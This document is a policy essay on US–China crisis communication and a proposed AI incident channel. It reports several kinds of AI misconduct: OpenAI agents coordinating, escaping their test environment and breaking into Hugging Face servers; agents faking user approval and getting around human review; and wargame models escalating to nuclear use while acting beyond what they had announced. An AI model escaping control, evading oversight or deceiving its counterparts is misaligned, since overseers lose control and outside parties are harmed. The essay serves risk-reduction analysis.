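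AI can raise many more false alarms than human analysts because it can examine many more ships. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 ships pass through a region and ten carry forbidden parts. An AI system examines them all, catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false. Human analysts with the same accuracy but only enough time to examine 100 ships would raise about one false alarm. A second, independent check of equal quality would cut the 109 alarms to about nine, eight of them real. Asking a chatbot to write up a chatbot's conclusion would not be an independent check.

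People may also be poor at checking AI output. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which users of language models spent less and less time examining the results and followed the AI even when they knew it was wrong. A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's default manner gave users false confidence. Both studies are about chatbot users in general, and intelligence services have review procedures meant to catch such errors. In the ship case, someone caught the error only after the aircraft had taken off.

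Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every level of classification, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Pentagon principles require AI systems to be traceable and reliable, but CNN found that different parts of the government use different tools and have no common standard for verifying the tools' output.

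### Whether a call about the ship could have helped

American officials found the error themselves before anyone boarded, so there was nothing yet to call Beijing about. They could have called earlier to ask what the ship carried, but that would have warned the crew and perhaps revealed that the Americans had intercepted information about the manifest. China would also have denied the charge whether or not it was true. It denied the charge over the *Yinhe* in 1993, and it took a search to settle the matter.

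A call would have been most useful if the boarding had gone ahead. Washington could have told Beijing that its forces had made a mistake, were leaving the ship and planned nothing else, and China could have confirmed the departure with the crew. Beijing would have found the reason for the mistake harder to believe. In 1999, Chinese leaders rejected the US explanation that it had bombed their embassy because the CIA had the wrong location for a supply office. Blaming a chatbot for misreading the manifest would have been at least as embarrassing, though perhaps more plausible than the 1999 explanation, since by 2026 most people had seen a chatbot make something up.

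*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes two Chinese experts who draw different lessons. Shen Yi of Fudan University argues that AI safety cooperation is now a practical requirement for managing crises, and that it need not involve sharing algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, recommends the old practice of checking information against several sources. Tian's advice fits this case better because each government can follow it alone, and it would have stopped the false report before the military acted on it.

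### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the July incident, unlike the other one, nobody had decided, even mistakenly, to attack anything. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) when they began coordinating with one another between 8 and 13 July. Around 700 got out of their closed test environment and onto the internet. They attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, and obtained private data. OpenAI later published a 37-page report. The 虎嗅网 article calls the incident the first known case of AI systems breaking into an outside network on their own.

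These figures need some caution because the same article credits a senior analyst with stopping the ship operation, which goes beyond CNN's account. The article also doesn't say how long Hugging Face took to work out whose agents they were, or whom OpenAI told first and when. In a dispute between governments, those would be the most important facts about the episode. Here, both companies were American, and OpenAI had good reason to help Hugging Face find out what had happened.

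Most cases of AI systems slipping out of control are much smaller. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, had recorded 1,664 by 9 August 2026, including 306 in July, according to 虎嗅网. In some, agents faked a user's approval or got around human review. Most did no real damage, but with a few hundred coming to light in a month, it would be surprising if none ever reached a foreign government's computers.

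### If the target had been a Chinese state network

If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese defenders would have seen hundreds of intruders working together, quickly and with some skill, from the computers of a leading American AI company. They would have suspected the US government first. Spies often work through private companies' machines, and American officials had said all year that they meant to lead the world in military AI.

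The defenders could have looked for signs that no government was behind it. A spy service usually wants particular information and tries to stay hidden, while stray agents might take data of no intelligence value and not try to hide. But agents can also be stealthy, and a clumsy attack may be a decoy. The make of the AI system is also a poor clue to who is using it. A week before CNN's report, the US company Anthropic said it had stopped an Iran-linked actor from using its Claude models to compile targeting material on the US Navy, as Schuler recounts.

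China would probably not have retaliated with force over stolen data. In 2015 American officials blamed Chinese hackers for taking the personnel records of more than 21 million people, and the United States did not respond militarily. An intrusion into a power grid or a missile command would carry a greater risk of retaliation, because spying and preparing sabotage look much the same at first. A government that fears sabotage may feel it has to act before it knows which of the two is happening.

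A call could help a good deal here, more than in the ship case, but it would have two weaknesses. First, the American official who answered might know nothing about the intrusion, since the people who could explain it would work for OpenAI. In 1967 Moscow could ask its own ships whether American aircraft had joined the fighting, whereas Washington would have to ask a company that might still be finding out what its agents were doing and would be consulting its lawyers. Second, an honest first answer would be "we don't know yet", which Chinese officials might take as stalling.

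The other weakness is that a guilty government would also say "we did not order this". Washington would need to back up its denial with things China could check, such as records of what the agents did, a list of the data they took and help in removing them. Switching the agents off at an announced time would show only that the Americans could stop the attack, which would also be true if they had ordered it. The records would be better evidence, especially if they matched traces that Chinese investigators had already found and not disclosed.

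OpenAI might not want to give those records to Beijing, because they would reveal how its agents work. Neither OpenAI nor the government could honestly promise that such an incident would not happen again.

### When machines react to each other

Both incidents left people at least some time to think. Flying a boarding party out to a ship takes hours, and officials found the error during that time. Hegseth's strategy covers AI for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. If AI shortened those steps and nobody allowed more time for checks, officials might not find a similar mistake until after the boarding.

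The danger is greater when both sides automate. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell steeply and recovered within about half an hour, as trading programs sold to one another faster than people could follow. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the main futures contract for five seconds. Paul Scharre has warned of a similar "flash war", in which one side's automated defences respond to a movement by the other's, which respond in turn, even though each system might be working as its designers intended.

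A telephone call is too slow to help during such an exchange. In 1967, the hotline took 17 minutes to bring Kosygin's ultimatum to Johnson. The equivalent of the five-second halt would have to be built into the machines beforehand, for example as a rule that they may not fire back without a person's approval. Governments could use calls and meetings to agree on such rules in calmer times. A call afterwards to explain why the shooting had started might well prevent another round, if people had taken over from the machines by then. Unlike the incidents with the ship and the agents, this danger is still hypothetical between the United States and China.

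### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied what language models would do if leaders took their advice or put them in charge. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, tested seven models on what a country should do in 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The advice of all seven also varied by country, and they often recommended milder action by China or Russia than by the United States or Britain.

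Differences between models may matter more for the risk of miscalculation than the models' average leaning. Two governments could give the same facts to two models and get different advice, and neither would know what advice the other had received. Human advisers have leanings too, but a rival's diplomats may have studied them for years.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional US–China crisis in teams, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they shifted significantly when the scenario was changed.

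The starkest results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action. The action could differ from the announcement, so a model could lie. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

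At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave the other side what it wanted, however badly it was doing, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Payne built in accidents that made an action more severe than the model had chosen. These occurred in 86% of the games.

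The announcements did little to reduce tensions, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to concessions. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but went further than it had said it would once they rose. It thereby built and then undermined a reputation for honesty, which is one of the few things that can make a crisis message believable.

The 95% figure is not an estimate of the chance that a real crisis would go nuclear. Payne ran only 21 games, and their rules made nuclear use an ordinary option. The models had no cities to lose, and no generals could argue against a strike. Payne did not test human leaders in the same games, so the figure cannot show that people would have been more careful. The developers of all three models have since released newer ones. No government is known to have let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons.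 In the ship case, the chatbot was used for the much narrower task of identifying a cargo, which none of these experiments tested.

They are more informative about advice. A leader whose AI system recommends retaliating can still phone the other leader first and learn something the recommendation didn't account for, perhaps that the last strike was an accident. The call is only worth making if the leader is willing to set the recommendation aside, as Johnson set aside the worries in the Situation Room when he answered Kosygin's threat politely in 1967.

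## The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, two days after CNN published its story about the Chinese ship, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He was probably not reacting to the story. An American official had said in May that the White House wanted some kind of channel, and in July sources told Reuters that Bessent would lead AI talks with China before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

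### The talks in New York

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, at JPMorgan's headquarters. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the idea as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. Bessent told reporters it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency".

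The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans would also bring up cyberattacks directed by AI and the misuse of agents, and would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. According to ThePrint, a source told Reuters that Washington feared a future Chinese model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. The same source said the Americans wanted to complain about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model to copy some of its abilities cheaply.

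Reuters had also just reported that OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring of 2026 and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. If the report is correct, the July break-in at Hugging Face was not the first of its kind, and stray American agents had already taken over a website in another country.

Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue, and its delegation raised them in Geneva in 2024, but this time the Chinese side discussed AI despite their exclusion.

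China did not say in New York whether it accepted Bessent's proposal. Li called the talks "not bad". The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges. Stanciuc notes that it listed AI next to trade and investment but did not mention an alert system. On 24 September a commerce ministry spokesman said Bessent and He had held a first dialogue on AI within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The spokesman didn't mention the proposal either.

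### The American and Chinese texts

As the summit ended on 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which included a passage on AI that The Korea Times quotes in full in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government issued its own list of results on 26 September, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

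| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
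| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two passages are so alike that the negotiators must have agreed on the wording, and then each side used its own name for AI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. Trump says he prefers it because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said that both presidents had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout and did not mention the new name.

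The difference is mostly cosmetic, but it could cause some trouble later. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. An official who took the American term in that sense might think a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo was too ordinary for a channel on "SI incidents". The Chinese version is less likely to be read that way.

The dates matter more, because a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. The Korea Times took the American phrase to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen in November. If that is right, Washington could count a conversation between Trump and Xi as the promised exchange, even if no AI specialists from the two governments met.

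Each government described the channel in one sentence, and neither defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, and that some people had compared the channel to a Cold War "red telephone". The Cold War hotline was more fully planned when it was agreed. Washington and Moscow had already chosen teleprinters and a cable route when they signed their hotline memorandum in 1963, and the line opened ten weeks later.

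Xinhua listed the planned military memorandum separately from the eight main results. This suggests that the two governments consider the AI channel civilian, although neither has said so.

### What each side wanted from November

The agreement may lack detail because the negotiators had little time. Someone close to the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, the state-linked commentary account, that time had been very short in September and that both sides planned to work on specifics in November. The account thought the two governments could realistically agree on a common way of grading risks and on which incidents a country must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what should happen if it fails to report. Without reports, it argued, nobody can build a record of cases or learn how the risks develop.

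Its last item was a call for China to take a full part in discussions of AI and for more countries to be heard, because everyone will be affected by deepfakes and unsafe models.

Bessent gave the US account of the channel on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He presented AI alongside two new bodies for trade and investment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said the AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep the technology subject to human judgement. He wanted each government to be able to use the channel to alert the other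 quickly when its models were involved in a serious incident, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. He also said Americans should have "no illusions" about how far the two countries' interests differ.

Taken literally, Bessent's words mean that each government would warn the other about its own models. This resembles the 1971 accident agreement between Washington and Moscow, under which the country that has the accident reports it. The arrangement makes sense because that country usually learns the facts first. But it relies on a government to tell a rival something embarrassing, which India did not do for two days after its missile landed in Pakistan.

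Under both agendas, somebody has to decide what to report. Gilad Abiri, like Bessent, is interested in testing. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

The two sides are further apart on other points. Yuyuan Tantian wants consequences for a government that fails to report, while Bessent had offered something much looser than a treaty. The proposal to bring in more countries contradicts American policy. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the dialogue in September but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said Washington rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The two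 governments could still agree on a form for reporting incidents, since that needs only their own consent, but the disagreement could take up much of the delegates' time, as the argument over chips did in Geneva.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that AI needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both phrases appear in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

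Trump's remark was a change of tone. When he and Xi approved the channel in September, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China's phrase repeated a point Xi had made during his visit to Washington, when he said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had gone further and reached an understanding on military AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. China's phrase about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it, because the phrase doesn't mention armed forces.

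Bessent also described the understanding in three ways. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first is broader than the other two. Warships already carry automatic guns that fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Read literally, the first version would forbid a more advanced AI system from doing the same job without a person. The other two would allow it, because shooting down one missile is not a major operation. Neither government likely meant to give up such weapons, so the narrower versions are probably closer to what the presidents discussed.

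Even under the broadest version, a human need only be "involved", which is a weaker standard than the "human control" over nuclear use that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. People were involved throughout the Chinese ship incident, and aircraft still took off because of the error.

If Xi did tell Trump that he wants people in charge of major operations, even an unwritten understanding has some value, because it tells Trump a little about how Xi thinks. But Xi's officers cannot follow an instruction they have never seen, and an American commander in a crisis could hardly rely on a remark that only the US treasury secretary has reported.

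### Whether the dialogue has met

Neither government is known to have announced a November meeting of the AI dialogue. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said it would "advance" the dialogue, which again leaves it unclear whether the presidents' conversation was itself the exchange. Five days after the summit, the picture caption on Abiri's column in Caixin still described the next round as planned for November. This is weak evidence that no round had taken place, because an editor may have reused the wording from September.

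Officials may have met quietly, but a delay seems more likely, because both governments had promised the dialogue in public and would have gained from announcing it. In 2024 each side published an account of the Geneva talks within about a day, although the talks had gone badly. Under its own wording, the White House could also count Trump and Xi's conversation about AI as the exchange. Beijing's wording allows this too, since the Shenzhen meeting was in November. Both governments can therefore claim to have kept the promise without having discussed what counts as an incident.

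There is no sign that the channel is operating. By early December, about ten weeks had passed since the summit, about as long as it took to open the Washington–Moscow hotline. On 17 November, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Governments don't always publish such arrangements, and the two governments could have exchanged telephone numbers privately. But a channel that companies know nothing about would be of limited use, because they will often be the first to discover an AI incident.

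### Why the Treasury is in charge

Finance ministries rarely lead talks on preventing dangerous misunderstandings. Diplomats and national security officials had led the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that the Americans treated those talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while China saw them partly as a "cooperation pillar" that would steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had. Intentionally or not, Washington has come closer to the Chinese approach by moving AI into the trade consultations.

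The arrangement has advantages. Bessent has Trump's confidence and He Lifeng is a vice-premier, so each can take a message to his president quickly. The New York talks were the eighth round of trade consultations, so their teams know each other and are used to taking each other's calls. American officials had no such working relationship in April 2001, when nobody at the Chinese foreign ministry would come to the telephone.

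The Treasury doesn't command military forces, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, belongs to the Commerce Department. If Chinese officials called Bessent's office about stray American AI agents, his staff would first have to find out whom to ask. He Lifeng's office would have the same problem if American officials called about Chinese agents. The two governments may intend to have other officials run the channel while Bessent and He Lifeng handle the talks, but they have not said so.

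A second weakness is the link with trade. China's commerce ministry said in September that it would follow up the New York talks, apparently including the part on AI, through the trade consultations. Beijing has cancelled useful talks before to show anger about something else, as it did with the military meetings in August 2022. If the tariff truce collapsed, China might suspend the trade consultations, and the AI talks could stop with them. But the link could also protect an AI dialogue that would not survive by itself, because both governments badly want the trade talks to continue.

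The third weakness is that the channel depends so much on Bessent. The Asia Society points out that the Geneva talks did not continue after the officials who ran them left, and the president can replace a treasury secretary at any time. A duty desk with written instructions would keep operating after Bessent left, which is one reason the missing details matter.

### Supporters and sceptics

American supporters mostly argue that the talks serve American security. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that several former officials think the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible argument to make to sceptics in Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to say little in the talks.

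Kelly and colleagues think the two countries need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Older cases mostly support this view. Indian and Pakistani officers speak every week, and their hotline was available when the two countries wanted a ceasefire in May 2025. But regular contact does not guarantee that a country will use its hotline. India did not use it in March 2022, although it was equally available then.

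In July, Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said a first meeting was "unlikely to solve any major problems", though it might settle basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model. In September he told Reuters that it was "now or never". He may have become more worried about the risks but no more hopeful about the talks.

In China, Tsinghua's Xiao Qian has made the fullest case for practical cooperation alongside competition. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue while incidents multiplied. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management was an effort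 to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), the Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, a phrase that concerns development at least as much as safety.

The most important American sceptic may be Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. He still approved the channel, perhaps because it requires so little of the United States. Kratsios's objection is narrower, since he accepts talks as long as they do not lead to international rules. Chinese critics mostly say the arrangement is too weak. Yuyuan Tantian, though optimistic, warned that the channel must not remain a verbal promise.

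### Accusations of copying and new chip controls

The two governments accused and restricted each other throughout. In June Kratsios accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of stealing, as American officials tend to describe distillation. In early September, less than two weeks before he proposed the alert system, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

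On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new measures cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing the chips. Bessent said afterwards that this remote access "has been curtailed". He also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may still buy with a licence, because it wanted to build up its own suppliers.

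Xi met Trump and discussed AI with him despite the restrictions, which supports the view that Beijing no longer makes progress on chips a condition for talking. It is less clear that Beijing will talk frankly. In the same interview, Bessent said that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A Chinese official deciding whether to report an accident with a Chinese model would have reason to worry that Washington would use the report to justify further controls. American officials would have a similar worry about admitting that a company had lost control of its agents, since China could cite the admission when arguing for international rules.

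Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda is trade, where they still have to complete the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what to do about the truce, which they extended in September by only two months, from 10 November. Neither government has announced anything on AI for Miami, and Washington has asked the G20 not to govern the technology. The presidents could still use their meeting to name the officials who will run the channel or to set a date for the dialogue. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

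## What an AI incident channel would have to specify

Naming the officials who run the channel would be easier than writing their instructions, which would have to specify which events to report, how soon, in how much detail, and what to do when a message arrives. Governments have written such instructions for nuclear accidents, epidemics and cybercrime, but all three systems had failures that an AI channel could repeat.

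### Three earlier notification systems

After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing for more than two days. By then radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, under which a country that has an accident must tell the states the accident may affect "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first notice has to give only the time, place and nature of the accident. The country can send the probable cause, weather data and radiation measurements later, as officials learn them.

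The duty applies only if radioactive material may cross a border and could affect another country's safety, and the country that had the accident makes that judgement. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility and no country has admitted the release. The amounts over Europe were too small to hurt anyone, so the country responsible could have argued that it was not required to report the release. The convention has worked better when hiding an accident was impossible. Japan informed the agency about Fukushima on the first day, although South Korea complained a few weeks later that Japan had not warned it before releasing contaminated water into the sea.

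Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers the comparison with disease. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, officials use a chart to assess whether an outbreak is serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, or likely to lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of these four apply, they must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. The WHO can also ask a country about a press report, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply.

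COVID-19 showed that the 24-hour rule guarantees little. The WHO's office in China learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority. It asked for details the next day, and Chinese officials supplied some on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome more than a week before anyone published it, and officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The 24 hours start only once officials have assessed an event, so a government that assesses slowly is not formally late. Reporting quickly can also hurt the country that reports. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa.

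The cybercrime hotline is the closest precedent, because Washington and Beijing set it up themselves. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. They also agreed to regular ministerial meetings and a hotline for resolving problems with requests about cybercrime. Officials practiced on a hypothetical case in 2016. Ministers met three times by the end of that year and once more in 2017, under a new name, before the meetings stopped. No public record shows the hotline settling a serious incident. By late 2018, American officials were saying that China had broken the promise, and prosecutors charged two hackers who they said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The hotline connected law enforcement officials, and Chinese police were unlikely to investigate their own country's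 intelligence service.

### Which events count, and who decides

The fullest proposal for an AI channel is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate.

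The definition would keep the number of alerts down, but it may be too narrow. The Hugging Face intrusion compromised a company's private data but hardly required a large-scale response, so officials could have decided not to report a similar one in China. The definition also omits the risk that the other government might mistake the event for an attack, which is the main reason for a channel between rivals.

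A chart like the WHO's could cover both points. Officials might ask whether the harm is serious or growing, whether the system has escaped its operator's control, whether it has reached or could reach the other country, and whether that country could mistake it for an attack. If two yes answers required a message, the Hugging Face intrusion would qualify, because the agents were out of control and on the open internet. The false report about the Chinese ship would also qualify, but no American commander would want to call Beijing before boarding a ship. The two governments would have to exempt military operations until they ended, or accept that officers would ignore the rule.

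Each government would probably insist on judging its own incidents, as countries do under the nuclear convention. The best remedy is to give each side the right to ask the other about an incident ("Is this yours?") and get an answer by a deadline, since there is no equivalent of the WHO to ask for them. The drawback is that asking alerts a possible attacker that its victim has noticed.

The negotiators would also have to settle which government must report an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of each country warning the other about its own models. But if a criminal group in a third country downloads a Chinese model and runs it on rented American servers, the Chinese developer may not know, while the American server company can switch the model off. A duty to report would work better if it fell on whichever government can reach the people running the system, with the model's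 home country helping where it can.

### Deadlines and contents

An AI incident channel could avoid the weakness in the health regulations by starting the deadline when a company or agency first tells its government about an incident, before anyone has assessed it. Two hours for a first message might be realistic, and a duty officer could acknowledge receipt within minutes without asking a superior. By contrast, the 2015 procedure for the Defense Telephone Link allows a day for a written reply, even in a crisis.

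A short deadline makes mistakes more likely, and a mistaken first message could do more harm than a late one. A fixed form, like the launch notices between Washington and Moscow, reduces this danger if the sender can enter "not known" in any field. At a minimum, the form would probably need to cover what the system is doing, where it is running, when the trouble started, whether it has stopped, how the other side can protect itself, and when the next message will come. The sender can explain the causes later, as under the nuclear convention. Elmgren and Koh suggest borrowing from existing schemes for classifying AI incidents, including one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

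The equipment also matters because escaped agents might disrupt ordinary email or forge messages. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), where Kelly and colleagues work, is developing CATALINK, a crisis messaging system meant to keep working when other networks fail. It would use open-source technology so governments would not have to trust a rival's machines. IST designed it for nuclear crises, but the same features would suit an AI channel.

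Better equipment would not have helped much with the calls China has declined. Freeman and McFarland argue that Americans expect a swift reply to a hotline message because the Soviet line worked that way, and that Beijing "evidently sees things differently". This is a reason to make acknowledging a message routine and separate from any political answer.

### Who staffs each end

Elmgren and Koh would put the American end of the channel in the State Department, which already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Chinese end would be run either by the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's main AI regulator) together, or by the regulator alone. They prefer civilian agencies because Beijing has often cut military contacts to show displeasure.

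Neither government has an obvious agency to run an AI incident channel. Asia Society counts nine American offices and agencies that could contribute, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, and finds that none clearly controls model evaluation or release decisions. It describes a similar problem in China.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue in which technical officials and company representatives would handle definitions, notification procedures and reviews of past incidents. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world. This division is sensible in principle, but nobody can be sure in the first hour of an intrusion whether it is civilian, so each desk should have to accept any message and pass it on. Godek and Elmgren's model is the 1998 maritime agreement, which has lasted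 a long time, though China declined to use it after the 2001 collision.

### How laboratories report to their governments

A government cannot report an incident that its companies have not told it about. The people who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies and universities, while officials have the power to act. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap". Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key element missing from the American proposal.

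Most existing reporting deadlines are too long. A 2025 California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models allows up to two days even when critical infrastructure has seriously failed. Chinese rules give the victims of an attack much less time. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. If American AI agents damaged a Chinese power station, Beijing might therefore learn of it before Washington.

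Companies also fear lawsuits and penalties. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm doubts this will hold in practice. The United States could go further and bar regulators from using a report against a company that files it promptly. But that would also protect careless companies, so the protection should probably cover only the report itself and leave people free to sue over the damage.

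*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses thresholds for mandatory reporting and channels for voluntary reporting. An AI channel probably needs both. Companies would have to report an escape across a border, while an engineer who saw a near miss could report it voluntarily, and anonymously if necessary. The laboratories' own exchange, the Frontier Model Forum, cannot replace such a channel. It shares vulnerabilities and threats among its members but plays no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides on the website of NIST, the American standards agency.

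### Rehearsals and what follows an alert

Officials can test a line every day, but only an exercise will show whether the staff on duty can reach the right engineer at night. Xiao has suggested joint or parallel scenario exercises. Parallel ones may be easier to start with, because each government can work through the same invented case at home and the two can then compare only the messages they would have sent. A joint exercise would be more valuable because it would reveal more about how each side makes decisions, but generals may object to it for the same reason.

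The agreement should also say what the receiving government does next. At a minimum, that government would acknowledge the message, share its own investigators' findings, and let technical staff on both sides talk directly. Godek and Elmgren would add a review after each incident.

A harder question is whether the receiver may punish the sender. Yuyuan Tantian wants consequences for a country that fails to report, but Omicron suggests that penalties for reporting are the more pressing problem. If Washington answered a Chinese alert with sanctions on the company involved, it would probably never get another. The two governments could promise not to publish an alert for, say, 30 days, and not to use it as grounds for trade restrictions. American officials would find that promise hard to keep once Congress heard about the incident.

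### Where the current proposals agree

Nearly everyone wants to start small. Tsinghua's Sun Chenghao told Phoenix TV in September 2026 that the American idea was technically feasible, that unofficial talks had already discussed it, and that the two sides should first define its scope and name contacts. Xiao would also begin with emergency contact points. According to China Daily, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public, before anyone negotiates detailed disclosure rules. MacCarthy and Schonander want mostly technical exchanges, perhaps with a commitment to talk between meetings about anything urgent.

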